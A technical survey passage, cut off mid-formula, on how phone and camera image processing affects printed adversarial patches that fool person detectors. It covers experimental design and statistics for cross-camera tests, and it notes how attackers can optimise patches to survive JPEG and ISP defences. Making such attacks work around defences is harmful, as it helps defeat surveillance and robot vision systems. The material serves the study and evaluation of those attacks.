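A phone's RAW file may already be partly processed, so a tester should first check how many colour values it stores per pixel. A file with three, such as Apple's ProRAW, has already been demosaiced and can't be used to compare demosaicing methods. Noise reduction on the sensor chip is harder to detect than demosaicing.

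Testers also cannot repeat the alignment and merging in modes that combine several frames, because the phone normally saves either one frame or the merged result. They cannot run a chosen file through the phone's own ISP either, so they have to use a software ISP instead. For comparison, it helps to save the phone's own JPEG of the same exposure where possible. If the model's scores on that JPEG are far from its scores on every reprocessed version, the software ISPs are missing something important.

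*RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids these limits by using simulation. It changed one factor at a time in simulated RAW images and measured how often models that control robot arms completed their tasks. Exposure had the largest effect. Moderate noise and very flat or very contrasty tone curves also lowered completion rates, while storing fewer brightness levels had little effect until only two or three bits were left. The experiment included no attacks and did not vary demosaicing, sharpening or compression.

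### Demosaicing

A Bayer sensor measures red at every second pixel of every second row, and blue in the same pattern at other pixels. It can therefore record red or blue stripes only if each pair of light and dark stripes is more than about four pixels wide. Any finer detail in those colours is an estimate. The sensor has twice as many green samples as red or blue ones, staggered from row to row, so it can record vertical or horizontal green stripes with pairs as narrow as about two pixels.

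In an earlier example, a patch 115 pixels wide had 50 pairs of stripes, or 2.3 pixels per pair. That is enough to resolve the stripes in green, but the sensor takes only 57 or 58 red samples across the patch, so in the red channel the stripes appear as seven or eight broad false bands.

Many demosaicing methods use the green channel to correct such errors, because in most scenes an edge appears in all three colours at once. This can work for black and white stripes, but it fails for stripes of red and blue ink that reflect the same amount of green, because the green channel then contains no edges to guide the correction. An attacker's optimisation can choose such colours. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) notes that demosaicing methods differ in how they rebuild edges, texture and colour, so two ISPs may turn the same red and blue stripes into different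 patterns.

Shrinking the photograph removes most of these errors. When a 4,032-pixel frame becomes 640 pixels wide, each input pixel is the average of a block about six pixels across. But the broad bands in the example, which are about 15 pixels wide, still cover more than two input pixels each. Demosaicing matters more when the camera has a low resolution or the software crops the frame instead of shrinking it.

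Demosaicing by simple interpolation also makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated, as *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) points out. An error in one red reading spreads to the pixels that the ISP fills in from it, producing a small blotch. Averaging removes these blotches less well than it removes independent noise, and a noise filter may preserve them as texture.

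### Noise reduction and sharpening

A noise filter has to smooth random variation without smoothing edges. One common design, the bilateral filter, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and gives little weight to neighbours of very different brightness:

$$\hat v_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_d^2} - \frac{(v_i - v_j)^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)$$

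where $v_j$ is the value of pixel $j$, $d_{ij}$ its distance from pixel $i$, and $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_v$ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in brightness.

The filter can nearly erase a faint pattern but preserve a high-contrast one of the same shape. Suppose $\sigma_v$ is 10 levels and a fine pattern alternates between 100 and 104. The difference of 4 levels reduces a neighbour's weight by only 8%, so the filter mixes light and dark pixels almost equally. With equal numbers of each at the same distances, the contrast falls from 4 levels to about 0.2. If the pattern alternates between 100 and 160 instead, pixels across an edge get almost no weight, and the contrast of 60 levels remains.

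ISPs usually smooth more strongly at high gain, so a pattern that survives in daylight may disappear indoors. The output also depends on the filter. When *A Reference-Free Framework* replaced one denoising network with another, the leftover noise and artefacts changed, and its predictions of image quality became less accurate, especially at high sensitivity.

Sharpening works in the opposite direction. The usual method blurs a copy of the picture and adds back the difference between the original and the copy:

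$$v' = v + a\,(v - v_{blur})$$

where $a$ is the strength. Take stripes two pixels wide with values of 100 and 140, a blur that averages three neighbouring pixels in a row, and $a = 1$. The dark pixels fall to 87 and the light ones rise to 153, so the contrast grows from 40 to 67. In a broad area of uniform colour, only the pixels beside an edge change. Sharpening can thus restore some of the contrast that the lens removed from a patch, or give it more than the printed original had.

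Most of this gain disappears if the software then shrinks the picture with a good filter, because sharpening barely changes the local average. Sharpening affects the model mainly when the patch's details are about the size of a pixel in the model's input.

Phones increasingly use neural networks for these jobs, and nobody appears to have published a test that isolates their effect on printed patches. The nearest evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) ran such detectors on real smartphone photographs and attributes their false alarms to the phones' processing and the detectors' training data, rather than to scene brightness. Its heavily processed photographs all came from phones released between 2018 and 2020, which mostly merged frames to reduce noise. Some current flagship phones also generate texture that the sensor did not record. Such a phone might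 replace part of a patch with realistic-looking fabric or leave it alone, and a tester can only find out by photographing the patch with the feature on and off.

### JPEG compression

JPEG separates a picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then divides each channel into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a sum of waves of different widths. The loss comes from rounding the strength $c$ of each wave to a multiple of a step $q$:

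$$\hat c = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

A wave weaker than half a step becomes zero. The steps are generally larger for finer waves, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

The table shows this for smooth vertical stripes in the brightness channel at quality 50, using the example steps from the JPEG standard. The faint stripes vary by 2 levels on either side of their average, and the bold ones by 40.

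| Width of one pair of stripes | Step | Faint stripes (strength 11) | Bold stripes (strength 226) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 10 | Kept at 88% | Kept at 102% |
| 4 pixels | 24 | Removed | Kept at 95% |
| 2.3 pixels | 61 | Removed | Kept at 108% |

JPEG removes the faint stripes unless they are wide. It barely changes the bold ones, though rounding makes the finest of them slightly stronger. Contrast only in colour is more easily lost, because JPEG halves colour resolution and normally rounds colour more coarsely.

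Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, tested compression using a real garment, a shirt covered with a repeating adversarial pattern in tiles 8 cm wide. He filmed a person wearing it from two metres away with a Google Pixel 7, then processed about 200 frames in several ways before running YOLOv2 on them.

| Treatment | Frames in which the detector missed the person |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
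| JPEG, quality 75 | 83% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 82% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 74% |
| Shrunk to half width | 79% |
| Shrunk to a quarter of the width | 7% |

In the text, Niederhut puts the largest loss from JPEG at 9 percentage points, but his own figures give 15. Both are far smaller than the loss from shrinking the frame to a quarter of its width. The frames came from about six seconds of video of one person, so they are nearly identical, and the small differences between the JPEG quality settings may be due to chance.

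The effect of JPEG compression depends on whether it happens before or after the picture is shrunk. A camera compresses the full-size photograph and the software shrinks it later, so much of what JPEG removes would have disappeared anyway. Shrinking the picture before compressing it is a harsher test, because JPEG then removes detail the model would have received. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) applied compression even earlier, saving the patch's design as a JPEG and reloading it before measuring its success. This tests the design file but provides little evidence about the effect of a camera, which compresses the patch at whatever size it has in the photograph, together with its surroundings.

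### Video compression

Surveillance and dashboard cameras normally deliver compressed video. A codec such as H.264 stores a complete frame only occasionally. It builds the other frames by moving blocks from neighbouring frames and adding a correction, which it rounds much as JPEG does. The same patch can therefore look different from one frame to the next even if nothing moves, and a still taken from a video is not equivalent to a photograph.

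Heavy compression can worsen detection even without an attack. In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) compressed 50 surveillance videos with H.264 at five levels and ran YOLOv5 on them. Raising the codec's compression setting from 22 to 37 (higher numbers mean stronger compression) did not hurt detection. At 42 and 47, detection was appreciably worse, especially in complex scenes with poor light and fast-moving targets. If a patch is tested on footage compressed that heavily, some detection failures could come from the codec rather than the patch.

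There is much less evidence about patches. Niederhut's frames came from a phone video, so his pattern had presumably survived the phone's compression before he applied JPEG. He had no uncompressed recording for comparison. *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) used the newer codec H.266 on still images with faint adversarial noise. The codec smoothed the noise, but the files became larger.

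Many surveillance systems cap the data rate. To stay under the cap when a patch has a lot of fine detail, the codec has to round more coarsely, possibly across the whole frame. This could blur the person wearing the patch whether or not its pattern is adversarial. A random patch with equally fine detail controls for this. To isolate the codec's effect, the tester can record all four conditions with as little compression as the camera allows, then encode the same clips at several compression levels, once at constant quality and once at a fixed data rate.

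### Faint perturbations

The idea that processing protects a model comes largely from attacks that change every pixel slightly. In the classic experiment, described in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed images altered this way on an office printer, photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone, cropped the photos automatically, and classified them with Inception v3.

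Their measure was the destruction rate. Of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, this is the share that it classified correctly again once the picture had been printed and photographed:

$$d = \frac{\text{adversarial images classified correctly after the change}}{\text{adversarial images that fooled the model before it}}$$

The table gives their results for randomly chosen images, with about 100 images per test.

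| Method of attack | Up to 16 levels per pixel | Up to 4 levels per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Many small steps | 40.4% | 52.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 72.2% | 90.3% |

Methods that take many small steps are more effective on the original files, but photography destroyed more of their attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest this is because these methods rely on subtler changes. When they selected only images on which the digital attack had fooled the model with high confidence, photography often destroyed a larger share of the many-step attacks than it did without this selection. The model's confidence on the original file is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will survive being photographed.

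They also applied simpler changes digitally to 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 16 levels. Changing brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the attacks made by the first two methods and less than 20% of those made by the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% of the attacks made in many steps.

The destruction rate can overstate how many attacks survive, because it counts an attack as surviving even if the model would also misclassify a photograph of the clean image. In one of the tests, the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 85% to 80% after the images were printed and photographed. A better version of the measure counts only images that the model still classifies correctly when their clean versions are photographed.

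Zhang and colleagues used the camera pipeline to defend against digital attacks. A neural network converts the attacked image back into an estimate of the RAW data, and a partly learned, partly conventional ISP then makes a new image for the model. The new image keeps the scene but loses much of the exact pixel detail the attack depended on. In their tests, this recovered more accuracy than earlier methods of cleaning images.

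An attacker who knows about the defence can run the picture through it and use a simple approximation of it only when computing how to change the pixels. In a supplement to their paper, Zhang and colleagues discuss how to modify the defence to withstand this kind of attack, which suggests that the original is vulnerable.

JPEG compression gives less protection when the attacker allows for it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an AI agent using JPEG at quality 60 had 40% accuracy on 60 attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the compression, and 8.3% when the attacker allowed for it. Attackers can also allow for a camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks made for particular hardware ISPs.

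The effect of compression also depends on the type of codec. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed attacked face images to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. With conventional codecs, tighter compression removed more of the perturbation, and JPEG 2000 was the most effective in almost every case. With neural codecs, file size made almost no difference.

### Large printed patches

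Wei and colleagues found that JPEG compression had a very different effect on printed patches. They compressed 120 photographs of each of three patches: their full design, one made without a simulated ISP, and one made with random ISP settings instead of those most harmful to the patch.

| Patch | ASR without added JPEG | ASR with added JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Made without a simulated ISP | 70.0% | 90.8% |
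| Made with random ISP settings | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Full design | 95.8% | 93.3% |

For the first patch, the number of successful photographs rose from 84 to 109. The photographs came in sets of five, each from a single camera and session, so the extra 25 could have come from as few as five sets. Wei and colleagues report no figure for compressed photographs of people without a patch or with a random one, so it is unclear how many of the new failures the pattern caused. The increase may also be a threshold effect, like the one in the first section's example. In digital tests, JPEG changed the detector's average precision by less than one percentage point for every patch.

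Simulated ISPs also tended to raise the success rate in the digital tests. AdvPatch and T-SEA in the table are earlier patches by other researchers.

| Pattern | ASR without a simulated ISP | ASR with four simulated ISPs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 8.5–14.9% |
| AdvPatch | 19.7% | 22.9–38.3% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 44.7–53.0% |
| Full design by Wei and colleagues | 54.4% | 57.4–73.8% |

The adversarial patterns don't explain all of the rise, since random noise became more successful too. But AdvPatch's lead over random noise also grew, from 12 percentage points to between 14 and 23. Wei and colleagues argue that ISPs naturally weaken attacks, citing the defence by Zhang and colleagues, but their own success rates suggest the opposite. Their average precision results are more mixed, since the simulated ISPs slightly weakened T-SEA by that measure.

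The two sets of results are compatible because they come from very different attacks. A faint digital perturbation may change each pixel by only a few levels, which is small enough for noise filters to smooth out and JPEG to round to zero. The attacker also computed it for exact pixel values, so any reprocessing alters it in ways the attacker did not plan for. A printed patch can use the full contrast of the ink and shapes many pixels wide. By the time a tester compresses the photograph, the lens, the ISP and usually one round of compression have already removed most of the pattern's fragile detail, so the tester's compression removes little more.

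JPEG compression can still stop some patches from working, however. *DRIFT* (2026) put adversarial patches into the simulated camera views of robot-control models. JPEG at a quality of about 50 to 60 or lower largely blocked the attack in three of the four groups of tasks, with attack success rates of 0–12%. At quality 50, an attacker who included JPEG in the optimisation raised the success rate from 2% to 28.7%. These patches never had to work through a real camera, so the optimisation could use fine detail that JPEG removes. *DePatch* (2024), by contrast, reports consistent results under JPEG and attributes them to similar image changes in the simulation used to make the patch.

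To check how much a patch depends on fine detail, a tester can blur the digital design until everything narrower than, say, two pixels of the model's input is gone, then print it and photograph it beside the original under the same conditions. If both versions work equally well, the coarse shapes are enough, and a camera that removes only finer detail is unlikely to stop the attack. If only the original works, the attack depends on detail that a different noise filter or codec could remove.

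## Testing the same attack on several cameras

To find out whether a patch's success depends on the camera, a tester has to photograph every patch with every camera, which is called a crossed design. If the camera changes along with the patch, as it did when the laboratory in the first section switched phones, the two are confounded and no later analysis can separate their effects.

Every camera should photograph the same printed copy of the attack, so that the printer alone can't explain a difference between their results. Tests with one camera often leave the printer's effect uncertain. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) lists three possible causes of any gap between its simulated and physical results, which its data can't separate: the rendering software, the printer and its material, and the use of a diecast model car indoors.

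A crossed test measures only differences between cameras, so it misses any loss of effectiveness they all cause equally. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested printed patches by placing them on printed photographs of people and photographing these "paper dolls". The patches worked less well than in digital simulations. Because the prints looked faithful, the researchers attributed most of the loss to the imaging process, such as pixelation, compression and the camera's processing. That explanation could be right even if a crossed test found no difference between cameras, because every camera might weaken the patches equally.

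### Running the test

The table lists the other parts of the design, what can go wrong without each, and how a tester might notice.

| Part of the design | Risk without it | How the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras in the same session | The light or the wearer's pose changes between cameras | The first camera gives a different result when the tester repeats it at the end |
| Matched framing | The patch is larger in one camera's pictures | The patch's width at the model's input differs between cameras |
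| Random order | A gradual change in light or posture coincides with one patch or camera | Scores rise or fall with the number of the photograph |
| Controls in every frame | A failure caused by the camera counts as a success for the patch | Usually nothing reveals it afterwards |
| Several sessions | An accident of one day looks like a property of a camera | The ranking of the cameras changes on another day |
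| One model and one resizing method | A difference in software looks like a difference between cameras | The same stored file gets different scores on two computers |

Framing is the hardest part to match. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark of 23 physical attacks, reports that strictly aligned photographs are difficult to obtain in the real world and uses simulation instead. Simulation aligns the images perfectly, but it replaces the real cameras.

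A tester using real cameras can keep them all at the same distance and crop the finished pictures to the same field of view before resizing. In an earlier example, a patch 10 metres away was 18 pixels wide at the model's input with a 70-degree camera but only 9 with a 110-degree one. Cropping the wider picture to the middle 49% of its width makes the patch 18 pixels wide there too. The uncropped frame is the right input for a claim about an installed camera, so both versions are worth testing.

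Cameras placed side by side also see the patch from different angles. If the lenses are 10 cm apart, the angles differ by about 0.6 degrees at 10 metres, which is probably harmless, but by 11 degrees at half a metre. Mounting the cameras one after another on the same tripod avoids this, provided the scene stays still. With a person in the scene, it is better to place the cameras side by side, trigger them at the same time, and swap their positions between sessions.

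A second viewpoint can make a large difference to the measured effect of an attack. Biton and colleagues optimised projected patches for four objects in front of a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Average confidence under attack was 0.14 when they scored a single lens and 0.44 when they took the higher of the two lenses' scores. Ordinary variation accounts for some of the rise, because the higher of two scores is never below either one.

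*Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a crossed experiment with one camera. The researchers fixed each patch to a sheet of Plexiglas and photographed a target object at five distances, with the patch in two positions and under two kinds of bulb. They locked the white balance, exposure and focus, and included a plain white patch as a control. After placing a patch, they didn't touch it until they had photographed it under both bulbs. The same rule suits a test of several cameras, because if the patch stays in place while every camera photographs it, a slightly crooked placement affects them all alike. The experiment's weak point is that the photographs without a patch always came first.

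A second person without a patch can serve as the control in each frame. If the detector misses both people, the camera or the scene is a likely cause. The two people should swap roles between sessions, because one may be easier to detect.

### Six cameras and three patches

Wei and colleagues published the most direct test of this kind. They used two cameras and four phones. In each of four sessions, they took five images of each patch with each device, for a total of 20 images per patch and device. One person carried the patch and another stood in the same frame without one. The detector was YOLOv5.

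The patches were random noise, two earlier designs called AdvPatch (Thys et al., 2019) and T-SEA (Huang et al., 2023), and three versions of the researchers' own patch. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each camera. The last column is calculated from the AdvPatch results.

| Camera | Random noise | T-SEA | AdvPatch | 95% interval for AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony α7R4 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 8–42% |
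| Canon DS126231 | 0% | 0% | 35% | 18–57% |
| iPhone 15 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0–16% |
| Redmi K20 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3–30% |
| Huawei P50 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 8–42% |
| Samsung S22 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 8–42% |

In the scene at the start of the first section, AdvPatch worked on only one of the six cameras, the Samsung. Over all 20 images, however, it worked as often on the Sony and the Huawei as on the Samsung, and more often on the Canon. The result from that one scene therefore doesn't show which camera is vulnerable.

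The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ images, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an interval of zero width for the iPhone, as if 20 failures proved that the patch could never work. The Wilson interval runs up to 16%, so the true rate on the iPhone could be about the same as the average over all six cameras.

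### Do the cameras really differ?

AdvPatch succeeded in 21 of 120 images. If all the cameras had the same true rate, each would be expected to have 3.5 successes and 16.5 failures. A chi-squared test adds up the squared departures from these numbers:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{6}\left[\frac{(s_k - 3.5)^2}{3.5} + \frac{(s_k - 3.5)^2}{16.5}\right]$$

where $s_k$ is the number of successes on camera $k$. The counts are 4, 7, 0, 2, 4 and 4, so the squared departures sum to 27.5 and $\chi^2$ is $7.9 + 1.7$, or about 9.5. With six cameras the test has 5 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 9% of the time ($p \approx 0.09$). The approximation is rough because the expected successes are so few.

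The difference between the Canon and the iPhone is weak evidence on its own, because this pair stands out only for having the highest and lowest rates of the six cameras. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives $p = 0.008$ for 7 out of 20 against 0 out of 20. Six cameras make 15 pairs, and multiplying by 15 to correct for choosing this one gives about 0.12.

Both calculations treat the 20 images as independent, which they probably aren't. Five pictures that one camera takes of the same people in the same light will often succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides $\chi^2$ by

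$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of images in a set and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A cloudy session that affects every camera equally does not count towards $\rho$, since it can't create a difference between cameras. With sets of five and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, which leaves a $\chi^2$ of 3.2 and a $p$ of about 0.67.

A permutation test avoids guessing the correlation, provided the tester kept the results of each session:

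1. Count the successes in each set of five images.
2. Within each session, shuffle the six counts among the six cameras at random.
3. Add up each camera's shuffled counts and calculate $\chi^2$ again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one is $p$.

The results from Wei and colleagues therefore suggest, but do not establish, that AdvPatch's success rate differs between cameras. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites them as showing that variability across cameras can strongly affect an attack's stability, but these success rates do not support a claim that strong.

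The evidence that AdvPatch works better than random noise is stronger. Random noise never hid the person in 120 images, so carrying a printed sheet did not by itself defeat the detector on any of the cameras. The 21 successes for AdvPatch must have come from at least six of its 24 sets of images. Even six of 24 sets, compared with none of 24 for random noise, gives $p \approx 0.02$ in Fisher's test if the sets are independent.

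T-SEA succeeded in one of 120 images, so its results are almost no use for comparing the cameras. A patch that always fails or always works can't show a difference in success rate. T-SEA's one success was on the iPhone, where AdvPatch never worked, but a single success may be due to chance.

T-SEA's failure is still surprising, because it did much better than AdvPatch in the digital tests. Wei and colleagues attribute its poor physical result to their scoring rule, which counted an attack as a failure if any box remained, even one that covered only half the body. T-SEA often makes the detector draw several boxes around parts of a person. A tester should settle such rules before comparing cameras, since a small difference in processing could decide whether the detector still draws a partial box.

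The physical tests also used a different confidence threshold, the detector's usual 0.25, according to Wei and colleagues. The digital tests used 0.001. A lower threshold normally makes it harder to hide a person, so this difference cannot easily explain why T-SEA did better in the digital tests.

More photographs would help, especially if they were spread over more sessions. To tell a true rate of 20% from one of 35% four times out of five, a tester needs about 140 independent images per camera, or about 40 to tell 20% from 50%. If the correlation within a set is 0.5, 20 images taken in four sets of five give only as much information as about seven independent images, while 20 taken in ten sets of two give as much as about 13.

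The six devices also included no surveillance camera, although person detectors often run on surveillance video. In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues list industrial and surveillance cameras, a simulation of the lens, and other detectors as future work. The group's follow-up preprint, *Challenging AI+Camera Systems with Physical Adversarial Attacks*, again describes tests on two cameras and four phones, none of them a surveillance camera.

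### Using confidence scores instead

Success rates discard most of a detector's output. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, a patch that lowers the detector's confidence in a person from 0.92 to 0.30 counts as a failure, just like a patch that has no effect.

The unpatched person in the frame makes a paired comparison possible. The tester converts each confidence $c$ to the scale of the detector's internal score and takes the difference between the two people:

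$$d = \ln\frac{c_{control}}{1 - c_{control}} - \ln\frac{c_{patched}}{1 - c_{patched}}$$

Here are invented scores from three cameras:

| Camera | Control | Patched | $d$ | Detector misses the patched person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.60 | 2.0 | No |
| B | 0.92 | 0.30 | 3.3 | No |
| C | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.0 | No |

The attack success rate is 0% on all three cameras, but the patch is clearly more effective on camera B. The confidence score for the patched person is much lower on camera C than on camera A, but the control's score is lower by about as much, so the patch is no more effective on C than on A.

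The conversion from internal score to confidence matters because an equal change in score moves a high confidence less than a middling one, as in the first section's example of a detection threshold. This could explain part of why Wei and colleagues report that detection confidence varied considerably from camera to camera for people with patches but stayed relatively stable for people without them.

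One of their simulated examples suggests that this explanation is incomplete. With T-SEA in the picture, a person's confidence was 0.92 under one simulated image signal processor (ISP) and 0.71 under another. The same change in internal score would move an unpatched person from 0.95 to 0.80, but they describe the change in confidence for unpatched people as small. Such evidence would show that a pattern is fragile, though they chose which example to display. A full set of paired scores from the six real cameras would be much more informative than the success rates, and the researchers could produce it without new photographs if they kept the originals.

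To collect such scores, the tester should save every box the detector proposes, however low its confidence, and use the highest-confidence box that overlaps each person's known position. If no saved box overlaps a person, the tester can record the lowest confidence the software saves and note that the true value may be lower. The conversion is only approximate for YOLOv5, because it calculates confidence by multiplying two probabilities, so the model's raw outputs are better where they are available.

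Continuous scores still need to be compared with their normal variation. When He and colleagues tested scratched camera covers, they treated a distance estimate as an effect of the attack only if it fell outside a band of normal variation. For patches, testers can calculate a separate band for each camera from repeated frames of the control conditions.

With scores for every combination, the tester can use analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Biton and colleagues used it to analyze 81 runs of a projected patch, one for each combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. Distance had by far the clearest effect. Room light had no statistically significant effect ($p = 0.33$), and they conclude that the attack is robust to changes in lighting.

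That conclusion goes too far, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. The median drop in confidence fell steadily from 12.7% at the lowest light level to 8.9% at the highest. Testers can easily make the same mistake when comparing cameras. Before claiming that two cameras are interchangeable, a tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit.

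### Do simulated ISPs weaken attacks?

The digital tests by Wei and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, mostly contradict their claim that ISPs weaken attacks. In the full results for seven earlier patches under four simulated ISPs, the success rate was higher than without a simulated ISP in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception was AdvT-shirt, a clothing pattern, whose success rate fell from 14.6% to 14.1% under the fourth ISP.

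Random noise also became more successful, so the next table gives each patch's success rate minus that of random noise under the same ISP, in percentage points.

| Patch | No simulated ISP | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12.4 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| AdvT-shirt | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| AdvCloak | 5.3 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 7.3 |
| NAP | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
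| LAP | −1.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| TC-EGA | 1.5 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| T-SEA | 37.2 | 38.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

The patches' advantage over random noise still grew in 25 of the 28 comparisons. Many of the changes are small, and the comparisons are not independent because the tests reused the same 855 people. But the results give no indication that an ordinary ISP protects the detector.

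Average precision mostly agrees. For the six patches other than T-SEA, the simulated ISPs lowered it in 23 of 24 comparisons, which means either the attack was stronger or the detector was less accurate in general. For T-SEA, they raised it in all four comparisons.

The paper's main text does not explain the rise for random noise. One possible cause is that the baseline, the number of detections without an attack, came from images that had not gone through the simulated ISP. Suppose the detector finds 800 people in the original photographs and 760 after an ISP has processed them, with no patch in either case. If the tester uses 800 as the baseline for the processed images, the ASR would be 5% without any attack. A row for unpatched people under each ISP would show whether this happened.

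Another possible cause is that the photographs were processed twice. They came from an existing dataset, so real cameras had already denoised them and adjusted their colour and tone. The simulated ISP repeated some of this, which could make people slightly harder to detect, especially those already close to the threshold. The pasted patch had not been through an ISP before. The table therefore compares photographs processed once with photographs processed twice, and the column without a simulated ISP does not show how a detector would perform on unprocessed images.

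The figures are compatible with a weaker version of the claim, that some settings weaken some patches. Wei and colleagues searched for harmful settings when they designed their own patch. Finding such settings shows what an ISP can do to a patch, but not what a typical camera does.

### When the camera makes little difference

Some attacks appear to work about equally well on different cameras. The long-range patch that Cheng and colleagues tested on three phones had success rates between 68% and 74%.

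In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected patterns of near-infrared light, which people can't see, onto traffic signs. They compared cameras in an indoor test, using patterns meant to make a classifier read a higher speed limit as a lower one. All ten patterns worked with a Raspberry Pi camera, and nine worked with a Leopard Imaging camera, which has a different make of sensor.

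With so few patterns, the intervals are wide, at 72–100% for the first camera and 60–98% for the second. The results are compatible with no difference between the cameras or with a substantial one. Because every pattern succeeded on the first camera, the test could not have shown whether some only just succeeded.

The difference is probably small, though. The patterns were squares on a 16-by-16 grid, which are coarse enough to survive most processing, and the researchers optimised them over random changes in brightness and alignment. They also point out that camera sensors have very similar sensitivity to near-infrared light.

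Moving the camera seems to have affected the results more than replacing it. In a related test, the success rate was 100% with the camera 5 metres from the sign and 2 metres to the side, but 50% with the camera half a metre further to the side. A tester who put a different camera in each position could easily have attributed the difference to the cameras.

The attack also requires a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues assume such a camera throughout, and argue that many car cameras lack the filter because it would impair their vision in low light. Most phone cameras have one, so the attack would probably fail on them. A test on two cameras without filters would find that the camera makes almost no difference, but that result would apply only to cameras without filters. Including an ordinary phone in the test might reveal an enormous difference.

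Researchers sometimes extend a result to other cameras without testing them. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes an attack that uses radio interference instead of a pattern in the scene. The researchers tested it on a Samsung Galaxy A26 and hypothesise that it would work on other phones with the same family of sensor, because earlier attacks had carried over between similar cameras. Such transfer is more plausible for an attack on the sensor's electronics than for a printed patch, whose effect also depends on the lens and the ISP. But the other phones were not tested, so a table of results should leave them out.

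### Reporting results by camera

A paper should give the number of successes and the number of images for every camera and every condition, including the controls, so that readers can calculate confidence intervals and run statistical tests themselves. If the images came from several sessions, it should also give these counts for each session.

Failures belong in the table as well. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* discloses that its patches were also tested physically on models for which they had not been optimised, but it omits the results as "not good enough to be reported". If a laboratory drops a camera on which its patch failed without saying so, the average over the remaining cameras will be too high and the spread too small.

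The average success rate over cameras is useful only alongside the lowest and highest rates. A reader who wants to know whether an attack works on every camera needs the lowest rate, and a defender needs the highest. For AdvPatch, the summary would be an average of 17.5%, a low of 0% on the iPhone and a high of 35% on the Canon.

The gap between the two extremes exaggerates the real spread when there are few images. If six cameras all had a true rate of 17.5%, with 20 independent images each, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would still be a little over 20 percentage points on average. The gap for AdvPatch is 35. A better measure subtracts the variation expected from chance:

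$$\hat\sigma^2_{camera} = s^2 - \frac{\bar p(1 - \bar p)}{n}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the measured rates, $\bar p$ their average and $n$ the number of images per camera. The AdvPatch rates have a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points, and chance accounts for 8.5. Because variances subtract and standard deviations do not, the remainder is about 8 points. This estimate is itself very uncertain with six cameras, and correlation between images would reduce it, possibly to zero.

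The tester also has to separate the camera's effect on the attack from its effect on inputs that aren't attacks. *ColFigPhotoAttnNet* (2025) gives an example from a neighbouring field, the detection of fake fingers in photographs used to verify identity. It trained detectors on photographs from one phone and tested them on photographs from another. When the two phones were a Google Pixel and an iPhone 13, the detectors it compared wrongly rejected many genuine fingers, so changing the phone caused errors even without an attack.

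For patches, the relevant quantity is the interaction between attack and camera, meaning how much the attack's advantage over the control changes from one camera to another. With two cameras it is

$$I = (r_{A,adv} - r_{A,ctrl}) - (r_{B,adv} - r_{B,ctrl})$$

where each $r$ is the share of correct answers that become wrong. In an earlier invented test with 100 scenes, the adversarial patch scored 50% on camera A and 55% on camera B, and the random patch scored 12% and 38%. The interaction is $(50 - 12) - (55 - 38)$, or 21 percentage points. Treating the four rates as independent, its standard error is

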